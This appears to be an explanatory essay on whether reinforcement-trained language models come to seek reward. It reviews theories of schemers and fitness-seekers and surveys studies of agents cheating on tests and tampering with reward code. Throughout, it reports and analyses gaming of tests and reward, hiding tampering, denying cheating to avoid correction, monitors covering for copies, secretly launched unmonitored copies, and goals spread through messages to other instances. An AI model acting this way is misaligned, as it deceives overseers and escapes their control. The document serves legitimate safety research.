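Turner's comparison with evolution is the main reason to doubt that selecting for reward produces a desire for it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people do not generally seek copies of them. Carlsmith cites condom use as evidence that few people try to have as many children as possible. Selection also favours whatever usually accompanies success, such as enjoying sex or caring for one's children, and those desires were enough for people to reproduce.

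This shows that selection for a result need not create a desire for that result. It is weaker evidence about language models, because evolution shaped human desires long before anyone had a concept of a gene. The order is the same in Turner's timing argument but reversed for a language model, which learns the concept of reward before reinforcement learning shapes its behavior. A closer comparison would be people who had read about genetics before evolution shaped their desires, but no such people exist.

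A good argument supports the last premise, that the habit carries over. Whenever it helps on a task to work out what the grader will reward, training strengthens the tendency to do so, but a habit specific to sorting lists gets stronger only when the model sorts lists. The general tendency is also useful on a new kind of task, where the model has no specific habits yet.

But training might use only a few kinds of grader, in which case one habit for each could be enough. A model might also seek reward in some settings and not in others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it could rely on a sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. They therefore measure how much a model seeks reward on a particular range of inputs. Their experiments mostly involve coding, so they can't show how far reward-seeking extends.

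Redwood Research argues that "reward" and similar concepts apply poorly in many situations, and asks how a reward-seeker would interpret having full control over its reward process. Hibbard identified this problem in his own agent, whose description of its goal may match nothing in its model of the world. The same problem could arise in a conversation where nobody assigns a reward.

### Whose reward, and for how long?

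Reward-seekers also differ in how much of the future they care about. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period whose outcomes training pressures a model to consider. Training does not penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens after the episode. This period may differ from what a programmer would call an episode, such as one game of chess.

Carlsmith uses the term "reward-on-the-episode seeker" for a model that understands how its training works and values doing well by some part of the reward process in the current episode as an end in itself. He compares it to an engineer who values good performance reviews for their own sake, rather than the widgets she is supposed to design. Another engineer might want good reviews so she can get a raise and buy a house. A model like the second engineer seeks reward as a means to something else, and Carlsmith calls it a schemer if its purpose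 is to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seekers because both act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards.

A model might also want reward beyond the episode. For example, it might want to maximize its reward over all time. Carlsmith warns against assuming that training would produce this goal merely because it rewards good performance on each episode. A model with this goal may seek power to secure its reward, in which case he classes it as a schemer.

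Redwood Research adds agents with narrower and broader goals. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return from its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γ* · *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*² · *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. If *γ* is 1, every action then has the same return, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The two seekers' goals can conflict when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose an agent could use its third action to raise the reward already assigned to its first. That would increase the episode's total reward, but a return-on-the-action seeker would have no reason to do it, because the return on the third action, *G*₃, excludes rewards from before that action.

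An influence-seeker wants its own tendencies to shape a model's later behaviour, and will give up reward if necessary. One version, the deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the model that does the work after release. Unlike a schemer, it wants this influence for its own sake, and usually only while the current selection process or release lasts.

These differences show up when an agent has to choose between reward and what comes next. Suppose a model has three options:

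| Option | Reward now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The developer withdraws the model |
| B | 0.6 | The developer releases the model and assigns no more rewards |
| C | 0.2 | The developer gives it ten more episodes, each worth 0.9, and then withdraws it |

A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses A, and a deployment influence-seeker chooses B. An agent that wants the most reward over all time chooses C, which gives a total of 0.2 + 10 · 0.9 = 9.2.

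Even two copies of the same reward-seeker may have little reason to help each other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that such a model cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies working on different tasks generally don't share a goal.

### The behavioral selection model

Redwood Research groups these agents together as fitness-seekers, using what it calls the behavioral selection model. In this account, a network contains many patterns that influence its actions, and training strengthens a pattern if the actions it produces lead to its own selection. A simplified chain of causes for a coding model would be:

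actions → passing tests → reward → weight update → influence after release → long-term results

A fitness-seeker wants influence after release or something that leads fairly directly to it, such as reward. A schemer seeks influence as a means to a later result, such as a world with more of whatever it values. A third possibility is a kludge, a collection of more specific motives that together earn high reward, such as passing tests and writing code that a reward model scores highly.

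Training can also select for a goal that lies outside this direct chain. If a model's goal is a high number in the record and it can get one only by passing tests, it will pass them, and training will reinforce what it did. If it can edit the record after the weight update, as in the second of the five cases, training does not reinforce the edit. Whether training favours this goal therefore depends on what the model can do.

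Fitness-seekers, schemers and well-chosen kludges could all perform about equally well in training, so training performance alone doesn't determine which one a developer gets. Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are plausible because they need only one goal for all tasks and no extra reasoning about why that goal is useful. A schemer also needs to reason that reward serves its long-term aim, and to check whether something else would serve it better. If training never requires that reasoning, the model might lose it and simply want reward or influence.

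Carlsmith argues that a very wide range of long-term goals could give a model a reason to scheme by seeking reward in training, while far fewer goals would make it perform well without scheming. If training selected at random among goals that lead to high scores, schemers would be common. But training doesn't select at random, and it may penalise schemers for the time they spend on extra reasoning. Redwood Research judges fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers.

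Details of the training algorithm could also favour one fitness-seeker over another. PPO typically limits a single update to a change of about 20% in an action's probability. Once an action reaches that limit, a higher return doesn't reinforce it further. An agent that gave up a good chance of a moderate return for a small chance of an enormous one might therefore lose influence, even if its expected return went up. Redwood Research suggests this could favour influence-seekers, although it might equally produce agents that care less and less about additional return.

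A model driven by a kludge of separate habits needs no concept of reward. If a developer trained it using only unit tests and one reward model, a habit of passing the tests and a habit of scoring well on the reward model might be enough to earn nearly all the available reward.

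## What a reward-seeking model would do when nothing is being graded

After release, a model that wants only reward on its current episode will spend most of its time in episodes that nobody rewards. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says he thinks it is ambiguous what such a model would do if "reward on the current episode" matches nothing in its picture of the world. Meinke of Apollo Research writes that a reward-seeker in unfamiliar situations might behave very badly or perfectly fine.

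Carlsmith mostly avoids the question of what a model would do without grading by assuming that developers keep sampling users' conversations, rewarding them and updating the weights, much as Cursor does with Composer. The reward is then real but delayed. A frozen model whose developer does none of this might carry on as if it were in training or act on its weaker motives. It might also try to get someone to grade it, reconsider its goals, or work for a reward it expects later.

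### Carrying on as if in training

Some reward-seekers might always act as if they are in training, however strong the evidence against it. Mallen calls these "conditioning" reward-seekers. Such a model identifies the most likely way its situation could be a training episode and does what would earn reward there.

When someone asks about wine on a carpet, a reward-seeking model gives the advice that a grader would like. If a user supplies the faulty median test described earlier, the model returns 2 instead of 2.5, because a grader would presumably run that test. Nobody computes a reward in either conversation, but the model behaves as though somebody will. It would keep exploiting bad tests for as long as people used the model.

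Training has some tendency to produce a model that acts as if it is always being graded. Training episodes often resemble real use, so a model that reduces its effort whenever it classifies an episode as real use will sometimes do so in training by mistake. Suppose it misclassifies one training episode in 50, and its reward on those episodes drops from 1 to 0.5. Its average reward is then 0.01 lower than that of a model that always acts as if it is being graded.

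Mallen points out that this pressure may be weak, because a model in training may never be as sure that it is deployed as it will be after release. Training would then never correct what the model does when it is that sure.

### How likely grading has to be

A reward-seeker that does take the evidence into account has to weigh the chance of grading against its other goals. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

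Suppose the model must choose between pleasing a grader and following a rival motive, such as telling the user that the test is wrong. Pleasing the grader is worth 1 to the model if someone grades the episode and 0 if nobody does. The model thinks the probability of grading is *p*. Following the rival motive is worth *e* either way. Then

value of pleasing the grader = *p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *p*

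value of following the rival motive = *e*

The model pleases the grader when *p*, the chance it assigns to being graded, is greater than *e*, the strength of the rival motive relative to the wish for reward. If *e* is 0.05, the model returns the 2 that the faulty test expects when it thinks the chance of grading is 20%, but tells the user about the test when it thinks the chance is 1%. In training, where *p* is close to 1, the rival motive would never have decided this choice.

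If *e* is 0, a model with no other motive would work for the grader at any positive *p*, and would do so in the same way whether *p* is one in a million or 1. The two options tie only when *p* is also 0, as all actions did when Ring and Orseau's equations had no reward term. A model that reasons about evidence will hardly ever set *p* to 0, because a developer's statement that nobody is grading could itself be part of a training episode. So a pure reward-seeker would probably not become idle or erratic after release.

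A conditioning model ignores *p* and compares 1 with *e*, so it makes the same choice in every case below.

| Chance of grading, *p* | Rival motive, *e* | A model that weighs the chance | A model that assumes it is in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Pleases the grader | Pleases the grader |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | Follows the rival motive | Pleases the grader |
| 0.01 | 0 | Pleases the grader | Pleases the grader |
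| 0 | 0 | Has no preference | Pleases the grader |

Whether a weak motive improves the model's behaviour depends on the motive. Mallen suggests that a slightly virtuous reward-seeker might do better safety research than a pure one if it believed nobody was grading, because the pure one would care only about flaws a grader could notice. A slight desire for long-term power would do harm in the same circumstances.

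The wish for power could also do harm while the model still expected a grade. Mallen notes that some sabotage is unlikely to be discovered and so barely lowers the expected reward. The model could then score well and pursue power at the same time, and *e* would not have to exceed *p*.

A reward-seeker could run into this problem with its own copies. Suppose it secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. The copy probably concludes that nobody will train on what it does. Redwood Research notes that it is then unclear why the copy would help the instance that started it, or do anything in particular. The copy might still help out of habit, and the first instance might plan around this.

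### Trying to get a grade

As Carlsmith's distinction between actual and hypothetical reward implies, a model that wants actual reward has a reason to attract a grader. This could produce odd behaviour. Suppose a developer grades one ordinary conversation in 1,000, but half of the conversations in which the model does something alarming. Good conduct earns a reward of 1 when somebody grades it, and alarming conduct earns 0.1. If the model counts an ungraded conversation as 0, then

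good conduct is worth 0.001 · 1 = 0.001

alarming conduct is worth 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05

The model therefore misbehaves in order to get a grade. A conditioning model would compare 1 with 0.1 and behave well.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, good conduct earns 0 and alarming conduct earns −0.9. Alarming conduct is then worth 0.5 · (−0.9) = −0.45, and the model avoids graders. But the subtraction wouldn't affect training, because the baseline also falls by 1. Training on graded episodes therefore doesn't determine what an ungraded episode is worth to the model.

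If the developer trains on the conversations it grades, the updates discourage misbehaving for attention. A conversation that earns a reward of 0.1 falls well below the baseline set by good conduct, so the update makes such conversations less likely. The updates favour whatever earns high reward *given* that someone is grading, which is what a conditioning model aims at. But this correction doesn't happen if the developer has stopped training.

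A capable agent might instead build its own reward process, for example by copying the grader's code and running it on its own work. Whether it gains anything depends on what it counts as reward. A copy would give nothing to an agent that wants a pass from the developer's own grader, but an agent that wants a high number in some record could create the record and write a 1 in it. This would be nearly classic wireheading, except that the agent would first have to build the signal it then controls.

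### Rethinking the goal

Mallen's second essay on the subject, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes a hypothetical model that gets striking evidence that there is no reward. The model knows that its own work has transformed the systems around it and that the company does not train on such work. Wanting high reward was a coherent aim throughout training, but now there is no reward to seek. Mallen calls the model's behaviour in this situation "quite underdetermined". It might assume that it is in training after all, fall back on other drives, or start to reflect on what it should want.

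He worries about the last possibility because he expects goals about the distant future to have an advantage. A model that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire, but a model with a goal for the next fifty years has a reason to recruit help by leaving messages in memory files, chat channels or shared code that other copies will read. Such a goal might spread even if only one copy formed it, and only once. Fixed weights would not prevent this, since the other copies would receive the messages as ordinary input.

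This is speculation, as Mallen says of his whole analysis, and it seems far-fetched for a short conversation about carpets. It is more plausible for agents that work for weeks and keep notes. Continued training would make it less likely, because a reward-seeker would then have a clear reward to seek and less reason to reflect.

### Rewards that come later

Even if nobody grades a conversation today, a developer who keeps the transcript can grade it next year. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* considers a hypothetical model that could misbehave now without being caught. If the company later discovers the misconduct, it will probably give the episode a large negative reward or retrain the model more thoroughly. The model would likely understand this, so it may misbehave anyway if it cares about short-term reward, and hold back if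 it cares about something longer-term.

For a model that does care about late grades, the *p* in the illustration should be the chance that anyone *ever* grades the episode. Suppose that each month the developer has a 1% chance of picking a particular transcript from its archive to grade. The chance that it does so within two years is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. With *e* at 0.05, that is enough to change the model's choice. A developer could influence a frozen model just by keeping transcripts and sometimes grading them, if the model knew about this practice.

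Mallen points out that giving a reward takes very few resources, so an outsider, or another AI, could also promise one to any model that helps it take control from the developer. The promise would be credible if whoever made it looked likely to win. A model might even help without an offer, because it guesses that whoever ends up in power will reward those who helped.

Carlsmith mentions a stranger version, in which a model suspects it is in a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over and that rewards models that support takeovers. He considers this highly speculative because it depends on controversial assumptions about how such AIs would reason.

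The concern matters most in practice for models that monitor other models. A monitor that wants reward on its own episode normally has no reason to cover for a copy of itself, since it gains by reporting the copy's misconduct. A promise of later reward could change that. Mallen suggests that developers might delete the monitor's transcripts so that nobody could reward them later. Developers couldn't grade the deleted transcripts either, but he notes that they could rerun the monitor on the same material.

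### How long the episode seems to last

A model that cares about reward only within an episode has no reason to pursue a plan that would bring reward only after the episode ends. Carlsmith supposes that at least six months must pass before any AI could seize control of its reward process. A reward-seeker whose episode ends sooner has no incentive to join an attempt to seize control. If it could earn reward by reporting other AIs that were planning one, it would report them.

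An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, so it need not match a conversation. If a developer asks a model to confess whether it cheated on a task and rewards the confession separately, the task and the confession are two episodes, even if they occur in the same conversation. Work from many conversations might also earn a single reward, which would make it one episode.

In ordinary use, no shared reward marks where an episode ends, so a reward-seeking model would act on its own belief about where it ends. OpenAI quotes a model reasoning, in a test about falsifying a survey, that "we only care about grade for this conversation." A model with that belief would have to finish any takeover before the conversation ended. If it instead saw months of work across a company as one episode, it would have far more time and many more possible actions.

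Developers have some influence over this belief. Mallen suggests that a reward-seeker poses more risk when its task is to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" than when that work is split among many separate agents. Small tasks leave less room for ambitious plans, but the agents would cooperate less well on the whole project. Training during deployment could undo the benefit. If a developer rewarded each action for its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model might come to treat all of it as one episode.

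Carlsmith describes an extreme case in which developers often go back and edit the rewards of old episodes, and a model comes to want the reward stored for its episode never to change. The model then has a reason to guard the database forever, even though the episode took only an hour. Grading old transcripts can give a model a reason to behave well when nobody is watching, but it may also teach the model to care about a much longer future.

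### Reward beyond the episode

Some models might want reward for every copy that shares their weights, or for all their future episodes. They would have reasons to do things that a reward-on-the-episode seeker would not, such as hiding misconduct so that the developer keeps using them. In the confession example, a reward-on-the-episode seeker admits that it cheated if honest confessions earn reward. A model that also cares about later episodes might deny cheating to keep the developer from fixing the flaw that let it cheat.

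The denial lowers the model's reward on the confession, so training discourages denial. Training could then narrow the model's goal to the current episode. Alternatively, the model could learn to confess in training, so that the updates don't change its goal, and act on that goal later. A model that does this behaves much like a schemer.

In 2026, one team of safety researchers estimated how likely each outcome is for models in the near future, assuming that the model is a reward-seeker of one of these three kinds:

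| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only on the episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and guards that goal | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and does not guard that goal | 20% |

These figures are the team's tentative judgement, not experimental results, and they don't cover how likely a model is to seek reward at all. The team leaned towards a goal limited to the episode partly because it doubted that near-future models would be good at guarding their goals, and because it expected training to easily change what a model counts as itself. Still, it put a 45% chance on a goal that reaches beyond the episode, which is too high for a developer to rely on a short episode to limit the model.

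### Honest tests

A developer can test whether a model seeks reward by making it an honest offer of reward. In one version, the developer gives the model real control over the process that assigns its reward, in an isolated environment, and watches what it does. In another, the developer really will reward dishonest or harmful behaviour in that episode, and gives the model good evidence of this.

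The test makes the model an honest offer, whereas a trap tries to fool the model into thinking it can misbehave safely. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept the offer even if it knows the developer will stop using it the next day, because it doesn't care about the next day. The offer works less well on a schemer, which may want something the developer can't guess or may decide to wait for a better opportunity. A deployment influence-seeker would also refuse, since accepting could prevent its release.

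In an honest test, the developer in effect gives the model a delusion box, which raises Ring and Orseau's problem of belief. A model that expects a reward of 0.8 for its normal task, 1 for accepting a real offer, and 0 for accepting a false one should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be real.

A reward-seeking model has good reasons to doubt an offer to let it raise its own reward. Developers often deceive models in other tests, and a developer could interrupt the model as soon as it raised its reward, then train against that action. The offer would then not have been honest for a model that cares about reinforcement, because the update would make the action less likely.

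Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to trust them, but he is not sure that either would work. If developers repeatedly train against models that accept the offer, the remaining models may be those that do not believe it or, worse, those that want to stay in use.

Even a successful honest test doesn't show what a reward-seeking model would do in ordinary use, because the test offers a reward and ordinary use doesn't. A reward-seeker that always assumes it is in training and one that weighs the chance of being graded would both take the offer, but they could behave very differently with a customer.

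### A wish that the developer can satisfy

Developers might not need to know exactly what a reward-seeker does without a reward if they could give it the reward it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares reward-seeking to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but people who have eaten can attend to other things. A reward can be easier to provide than a meal. If the model only wanted a developer to calculate a weight update using a reward of 1, the developer could do so and never release the updated model.

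Suppose a model would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting 0. In theory, it will not try to seize control unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability that the developer will keep its promise. That threshold is 99% if the model trusts the promise completely, and about 69% if it thinks the promise is only 70% likely to hold.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers deliberately create a wish of this kind. A dam's spillway lets excess water out through a safe channel before it can damage the dam. Here, the excess water is the pressure from faulty rewards, which might otherwise strengthen deception or a desire for power. The proposal has three steps:

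1. Before reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model on documents that describe a wish to score well on the current task, according to a scoring function that the developer chooses.
2. During reinforcement learning, the scoring function is the one that computes the reward. When cheating earns reward, the developer hopes that the update will strengthen the wish to score well instead of a more dangerous motive.
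3. After release, the developer sets the function to give every acceptable answer the maximum score, and tells the model so.

The score is whatever the function would assign to the model's work, not a number in a file. In the proposal's analogy, a student takes pride in having earned a good grade even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. So the model would have no reason to tamper with a database, and the developer could satisfy the model without running any reward process.

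Suppose the model can't get a Python script to pass its tests. In training, it might call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program and reports success, and reason openly that it is doing this for the score. Once deployed, it would know it already had the maximum score, so it could try to fix the script and tell the user if it failed.

This only works if the model believes the developer. Suppose the model assigns probability *c* to the developer's claim that every acceptable answer scores 1, and otherwise expects only cheating to score 1. Cheating is then worth 1 either way, while honest work is worth *c* + *e*, where *e* is again the strength of the rival motive. The model works honestly when *c* + *e* is greater than 1, so if *e* is 0.05, it must be more than 95% sure that the claim is true. The researchers suggest letting the model read the scoring function, although a suspicious model might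 wonder whether that was also part of a test.

Satisfying the model's wish for a score also gives its other motives more influence. Mallen imagines a model whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. Once the developer has satisfied the 90%, the other 10% determines what the model pursues, though the model would still be careful not to lose its reward by getting caught. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a more general objection. People want only a limited amount of oxygen, but many also want to make the world better without limit, so their desires taken together are still unlimited. This is a strong objection to relying on satisfaction to contain a very powerful AI, but it matters less for a model that mostly wants to help and cheats only to score well.

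It isn't clear that training would leave a model like that. The wish to score well is enough to earn high reward, so it might displace the model's better motives. Further training in good behaviour might not restore them, since the model could give the right answers just to score well. Some cheating may also be a reflex. A model that calls `sys.exit(0)` out of habit will do so whether or not it has the score it wants.

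The proposal could even encourage cheating, because it tells the model that cheating for a score is acceptable in training. A model with one coherent wish may also plan better in unfamiliar situations than one with a collection of habits, which would make it more dangerous if the developer lost control of that wish.

Redwood Research was still running its experiments when it published the spillway proposal, but Mallen had tried an informal version of the satisfaction idea on Claude Opus 4.6. He showed the model a draft of his argument and offered it a choice between a charity donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation, refused to choose in the other, and generally denied having preferences of its own. These answers reveal little, because a model could give them whether it had no wish for reward or was hiding one.

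A satisfied model may also stop trying. Wanting a higher score may be what makes a model try again after its code has failed the tests ten times. A developer could restore the effort by offering extra score for better work, but that would give the model a reason to cheat again.

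## Evidence on whether language models pursue reward

A coding agent that edits a test file instead of fixing a function may be acting from habit, because training made such edits likely in similar situations. It may instead want the task to count as solved, by any means that makes the tests pass. Or it may be pursuing reward, and edit the file because it believes a grader will reward the result. All three explanations predict the same edit, so the edit alone does not show that the model is a reward-seeker.

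To separate them, researchers have to change what works, or what the model believes, and see what it does next.

| What changes | Learned habit | Wish to have the task count as solved | Pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual shortcut stops working | The model still tries it | It looks for another way to pass | It looks for another way to earn reward |
| The model learns that its grader likes double quotes, which don't affect whether the code passes | No change | No change | It uses double quotes |
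| The model learns that its grader fails anyone who cheats | No change | It stops, unless it expects to get away with cheating | It stops, unless it expects to get away with cheating |

The explanations can overlap. A habit could be as general as working out what a grader will score highly. If a grader decides whether a task counts as solved, trying to solve the task and trying to get reward usually lead to the same actions.

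### Cheating with no reward at stake

Released models cheat even though no training reward depends on the outcome. The security company Gray Swan measures how often in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. The tracker's score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

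These rates cover several kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent could do this out of carelessness or eagerness to finish, without any idea of a grader.

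The low rates are hard to interpret too. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs may care about doing the work properly, but a reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would also rarely cheat.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that language models cheated in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

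*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop such behaviour by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's files. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

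Cheating fell by three quarters, so it was not a habit unaffected by the prompt. The models could have cheated less because they wanted the task to count as solved, or because they were following instructions. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter wording made four models cheat more. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which suggests that some models were looking for another way to get the answer.

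Imitation explains some cheating better than any goal does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

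Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". An agent that wanted acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat that had just been rejected. Kwon and colleagues found much the same with rewards in the context, where seeing an attempt mattered far more than the score beside it.

The effect also carried over to new problems with empty records. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The first group may have learned from the example that cheating was acceptable, or simply continued a pattern.

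### High scores without a goal

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models small grid puzzles that earlier researchers designed to test safety. Some puzzles have two scores. The observed reward follows the puzzle's stated scoring rule, and the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the models the grid, their own identity and the available moves, but did not describe the goal or the scoring.

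In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden reward. In another puzzle, all four models took a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present. A model that cared about who was watching would have had a reason to act differently when the supervisor was there.

The most striking case came from Boat Race, where an agent is meant to travel around a circuit and earns reward for stepping on arrows. After step 36 of one run, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow. It continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth.

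The loop was a poor way to earn reward, though it looks a little like Olds's rats pressing the lever. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 9.43 in this puzzle, out of a possible 50 or so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as the designers intended and averaged 24.07. A model that was good at pursuing reward would have gone round the track, so a mistake or a local habit explains the loop better than reward-seeking does.

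Good scores can be equally misleading. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it didn't resist being shut down. Its reasoning showed that it had entered the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the models performed badly only because they didn't know the task. They told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, and its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This was still far below the 48.42 that the Thinking version earned without instructions. Missing information explained part of the failure, and the rest may have been a lack of skill.

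Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. This reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already good enough to find a strategy that increased the observed reward, and the update rule is enough to explain why they settled on it before finding a safer one.

### Rewarding the wrong behaviour in training

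Habit also explains most of the results when Africa and Ting let Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B grade themselves. The self-grading prompt was the same whether or not the grade was used as the reward, so the models could not have learned from it that high grades would be rewarded. The extra grade inflation when the grade was the reward came from the weight updates, which made high grades more common over 500 rounds of training.

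Self-grades rose less on tasks with clear answers. The gap between self-grade and accuracy was about 0.20 on film reviews, less than a quarter of the gap on summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that the certain reward for a high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. But this pattern doesn't require an attraction to reward, because if a model seldom gets much reward for honest work, the updates have less honest behaviour to strengthen. A better test of motive would be to tell the trained Llama model that its grade no longer counted and see whether it became more honest.

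An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether minor cheating could grow into reward tampering. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks where it could earn reward by cheating, first by echoing a user's political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the code for its reward, but didn't train it on what it did there.

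The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. A rate of 0.14% would have produced about 137 cases, so the first model's earlier training had an effect. When the researchers trained the first model not to flatter, it tampered much less often but did not stop entirely.

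The model had learned something more general than flattery or editing checklists. This could be a desire for reward, but a weak general habit of changing whatever determines the score fits the result better. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private place to plan, yet it left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. A model whose main goal was reward should have tampered with it far more often.

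### Turner's case for specification gaming

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in 2025, cites this experiment as support for his view that training with reward does not make reward a model's main goal. He reports 8 cases of tampering in 33,000 trials, but Anthropic reported 45 in 32,768. His figure is closer to the seven trials in which the model also hid the tampering, so he may have mixed up the two counts. His argument depends only on tampering being rare, which it was on either figure.

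Turner thinks people confuse two kinds of behaviour by calling both "reward hacking". In *reward optimisation*, an AI tries to raise its reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a function. He argues that nearly all the "reward hacking" researchers have seen is specification gaming. In an earlier comment, TurnTrout likewise described an AI as optimising for passing the tests rather than for reward.

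This is a good description of a coding agent that hardcodes the answers into a function. The agent can do this out of habit or a wish to pass the tests, without thinking about the reward that a training program will record. The same is true of most of the cheating that Kouremetis found.

Most readers who replied to the essay accepted that models weren't trying to seize their reward signals, but some thought Turner had drawn the distinction in the wrong place. One argued that o3 seems to want to "solve the task", and sometimes invents methods that training never rewarded. This reader thought o3's idea of the task was closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it includes tampering with test code. The same reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected stronger versions of this motive to be dangerous for similar reasons. Another asked whether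 models would learn to maximise reward more literally if rewards could take many values instead of just pass or fail.

In one case, an AI overwrote a timer to set its own running time to 0. One reader thought this looked more like reward optimisation than specification gaming. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, so it comes before the reward in the causal chain. On this account, the cheating that researchers have seen acts on the early part of the chain, but people discuss it as if the model were aiming at the reward.

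That reply addresses where the tampering occurs but not the model's motive. A model could leave its reward signal alone and still choose every action because it expected a grader to reward that action. Turner recognised this possibility and wrote that there was no experimental data on it because different motives can produce identical behaviour.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a test designed to separate these motives. They reasoned that if a model pursues reward, new beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour.

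One way to test whether a model pursues reward is to describe the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user asked for a random odd number. The model was a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a copy saved near the end of a training run. A stray block of metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4.

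The model may have answered 4 to get reward, or it may have treated the metadata as another instruction. Neither a habit of answering correctly nor a wish to solve the user's problem would lead to that answer. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity. Across their tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

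Prompts can also hide reward-seeking. When one model had to choose between a user's preference and a grader's, it followed the user's because it predicted that graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated a similar choice as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. A model that treats the prompt as a test may be responding to a grader it assumes is running the test instead of the one described in the prompt.

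Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's weights through synthetic document finetuning. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles, about a fictional world in which the belief was true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining. The documents described what graders or other parties preferred, but never how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

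The preferences concerned harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. Each option can produce working code.

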